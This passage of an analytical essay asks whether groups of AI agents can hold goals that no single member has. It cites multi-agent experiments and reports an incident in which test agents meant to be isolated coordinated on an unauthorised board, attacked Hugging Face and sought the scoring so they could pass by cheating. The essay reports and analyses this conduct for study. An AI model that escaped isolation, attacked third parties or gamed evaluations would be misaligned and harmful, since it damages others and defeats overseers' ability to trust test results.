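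He could also repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with a hospital. He could save the state of the whole firm, start 100 copies of it in a simulated environment, and announce the threat to 50 of them. If 45 of these looked for a new supplier and only 2 of the other 50 did, he could be confident that the threat caused the search.

Even then, the aim might belong to one of the agents. Nobody told them to preserve the firm, but language models learn from a vast amount of text, much of it about businesses trying to survive. An agent instructed to pay the monthly bills might also work out that it cannot pay them if the firm closes. The owner can read the agents' written reasoning, but this may not reveal what caused their behaviour.

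He could also replace one agent at a time with a simple program that only follows a routine. If the firm kept adapting to threats no matter which agent he replaced, no single agent's wish to preserve the firm would be necessary for this. But several agents might share that wish, and one might act on it when another didn't. To show that the goal belonged to the firm alone, he would have to find that every agent was pursuing something else, as in the case of the actor and the critic.

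Kulveit worries about what could happen as real corporations and states gradually hand over their thinking from people to AI systems. He believes that corporations and states treat people well partly because they need them, and compares this with countries that rely on oil or diamonds for income, which are less democratic on average. Filan pointed out that Norway has a lot of oil and is still democratic, and Kulveit replied that it may matter whether good institutions came first. The worry would be justified if a corporation's routines continued after they had stopped depending on people, even if the corporation did not aim at its own survival.

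### Experiments on group behaviour

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 agents using the same model played a game where the group could settle on one of two words. The researchers first measured how often an agent with no memory of the game chose each word. Then they ran the game 1,000 times and counted how often the group agreed on each. They did this with eleven pairs of words and four models. Sometimes the groups tended to agree on the word the agents were less likely to choose at the start. The results varied widely between models. Groups using Llama settled on the same word almost every time, while groups using GPT differed only mildly from their members.

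Conformity could produce a reversal of this kind. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models groups of 50 agents with the Curie-Weiss model, which physicists use for magnets. Each agent has a bias h towards one of two opinions, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. Let m be the average opinion, from −1 if everyone rejects a proposal to 1 if everyone supports it. In the usual form of the model, a large group settles where

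m = tanh(βm + h)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose that β is 1.5 and h is −0.1. When the group is evenly divided, each agent supports the proposal with a probability of about 45 per cent, so the agents are slightly biased against it. But if more than about 60 per cent of them support it at the start, others join them until m reaches 0.8, meaning that 90 per cent support it. When the researchers tried larger groups, β tended to stay the same or increase and the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups are therefore at least as likely to get stuck with an opinion against their members' bias.

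In both experiments, once the group has settled, most of its members choose the group's word or state its opinion, so neither experiment shows a group attitude that no member has. The hospital case is different because none of the trustees ever came to think that the new wing should open. The experiments also concern words and opinions rather than goals. But if agents could acquire a goal from one another in the same way, testing them separately would not reveal it.

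*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups that did have a goal. Ten agents using GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 127 and the agents all reason alike, they will never reach it, because ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten. They succeed if, for example, seven say 13 and three say 12.

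One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the difference between the total and the target, and Xₖ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. A negative S is harder to interpret, because if several agents make the same guess, the formula subtracts the same information several times.

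Riedl compared groups of agents given three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules of the game. The second also gave each agent an invented personality, and the third added instructions to think about what the other agents might do. Groups given any of the three showed signs of structure beyond the separate agents, but only agents given the third set took up stable, different roles that complemented one another in reaching the target.

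A few words in the instructions can affect whether agents form an integrated group. Riedl gave every agent the goal of matching the target, so their integration doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own. However, no agent had a plan for how the ten guesses should differ.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how some of the agents behaved in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company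 that hosts AI models and data. Most of those that joined hoped to learn how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could pass it by cheating.

The agents divided up the work, but no single agent was in charge. While the most prominent coordinator was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Yet the main coordinators of the attack were other agents.

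Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help what they called the "collective", by volunteering for experiments that would give the others useful information. One volunteer wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and it apparently did. Many volunteers had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One agent abandoned an experiment it had proposed, because the risk to its own task seemed too great.

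On 11 July, as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were acting on an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

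Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers think something outside the group probably ended these runs. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident used that model. They warn that the model made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

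### Whose goal it was

Separate goals could explain part of the attack, but not all of it. Each agent may have wanted to pass its own test, and cooperated because the others might discover something useful. This fits the 97 agents that wanted information about the scoring, the volunteers with little to lose, and the agent that abandoned its own experiment. It also requires very little coordination, because about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model and could be expected to reason alike. But it doesn't explain why agents shared discoveries that couldn't help them, or ran experiments whose results would arrive only after they had stopped.

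Alternatively, many agents may have shared the goal of finding a way for all of them to pass. This would explain the behaviour that separate goals don't, and agents often wrote that they were helping their "peers" or the "collective". An agent could have both this goal and its own. The evidence doesn't show how common the shared goal was, since only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

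We could try to separate these explanations by repeating the test in a secure simulation and truthfully telling some of the agents that they had already passed. An agent that cared only about its own result would then have no further reason to help, while one that shared the wider goal would continue helping.

The third possibility is that the goal belonged to the group but to none of its members. Nothing in the report requires this explanation. Unlike the hospital's three offices, or the actor and the critic, many of the agents explicitly represented the common aim, discussed how to achieve it and assigned one another parts of the work. The incident shows how a goal can spread through a group, or how many agents can have similar goals, but it is not an example of a group with a goal that none of its members has.

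It would be still harder to argue that the group aimed at its own survival. Agents did pass on their work before they stopped, and the most prominent coordinator had received its notes from the agent that started the board. But unlike the translation firm's maintenance agent, the group couldn't produce new members. New agents arrived because OpenAI started them. The group's sudden decline doesn't settle the question, since a creature that wants to survive can also be killed.

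### Between an aggregate and a corporate agent

The philosopher Alexei Grinbaum thinks the agents formed something new. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, calls it "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board on which they wrote. He argues that it was more than a statistical aggregate because it had four features:

- Nobody set out to create it.
- Its conventions and projects outlasted individual agents.
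- It was a single thing with different roles inside it, such as coordinators and recruiters.
- Agents treated its rules and assignments as reasons to act.

The last feature is the most important for Grinbaum. The agents produced the conventions by copying and answering one another, and the conventions then constrained them. He calls this loop "self-transcendence". For example, one agent asked the others to approve something it thought might be improper, and gave up the idea when one of them objected. To explain why it gave up, we need to know about the practice of objecting as well as the agent's original instructions.

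Grinbaum is right that a list of separate agents and their tasks would leave this out. But the four features are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem. He compares the Board with queues and markets, which also constrain the people who produce them. A queue can form without anyone planning it and outlast everyone who was in it at first, and people treat their place in it as a reason to wait, but nobody thinks a queue has a goal. An agent that writes "We should obey collective" evidently believes that a collective exists and has some authority, but people also obey customs, which aren't agents.

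Grinbaum accepts that the Board was less than a corporate agent, because it had no stable definition or unified way of making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible. The records support him, since they show that one agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The hospital's board of trustees, by contrast, has fixed members, votes and minutes.

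How much this matters depends on what a group needs to be an agent, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) contrasts several views. Peter French held that a corporation is an agent because its organisational chart and decision rules combine its members' intentions into a corporate decision. The Board had no structure or rules as definite as these. Christian List requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The shared notes arguably met the first requirement, and the agents could certainly act. But the agents posted many aims, some of which conflicted, and no procedure determined which were the group's. Velasquez holds that even a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense, because only a conscious mind really has them, so on his view the Board's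 lack of rules makes no difference.

Grinbaum's intermediate category therefore reasonably describes how the agents were organised, but it isn't a fourth way to attribute goals. The group could have had conventions and roles whether its members pursued separate goals or a shared one.

He also describes how, within days, journalists were writing about the group as if it had a single mind, calling it a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". In his account, people tend to retell a gradual process as if it had begun with a founding act, like the oath that the fallen angels swear on Mount Hermon in the Book of Enoch. The first message on the main board might come to be retold as such an act, although it was only a request for help with an impossible task. Grinbaum warns that once the collective becomes the culprit in such a story, the people who designed, deployed and supervised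 the agents may receive less scrutiny.
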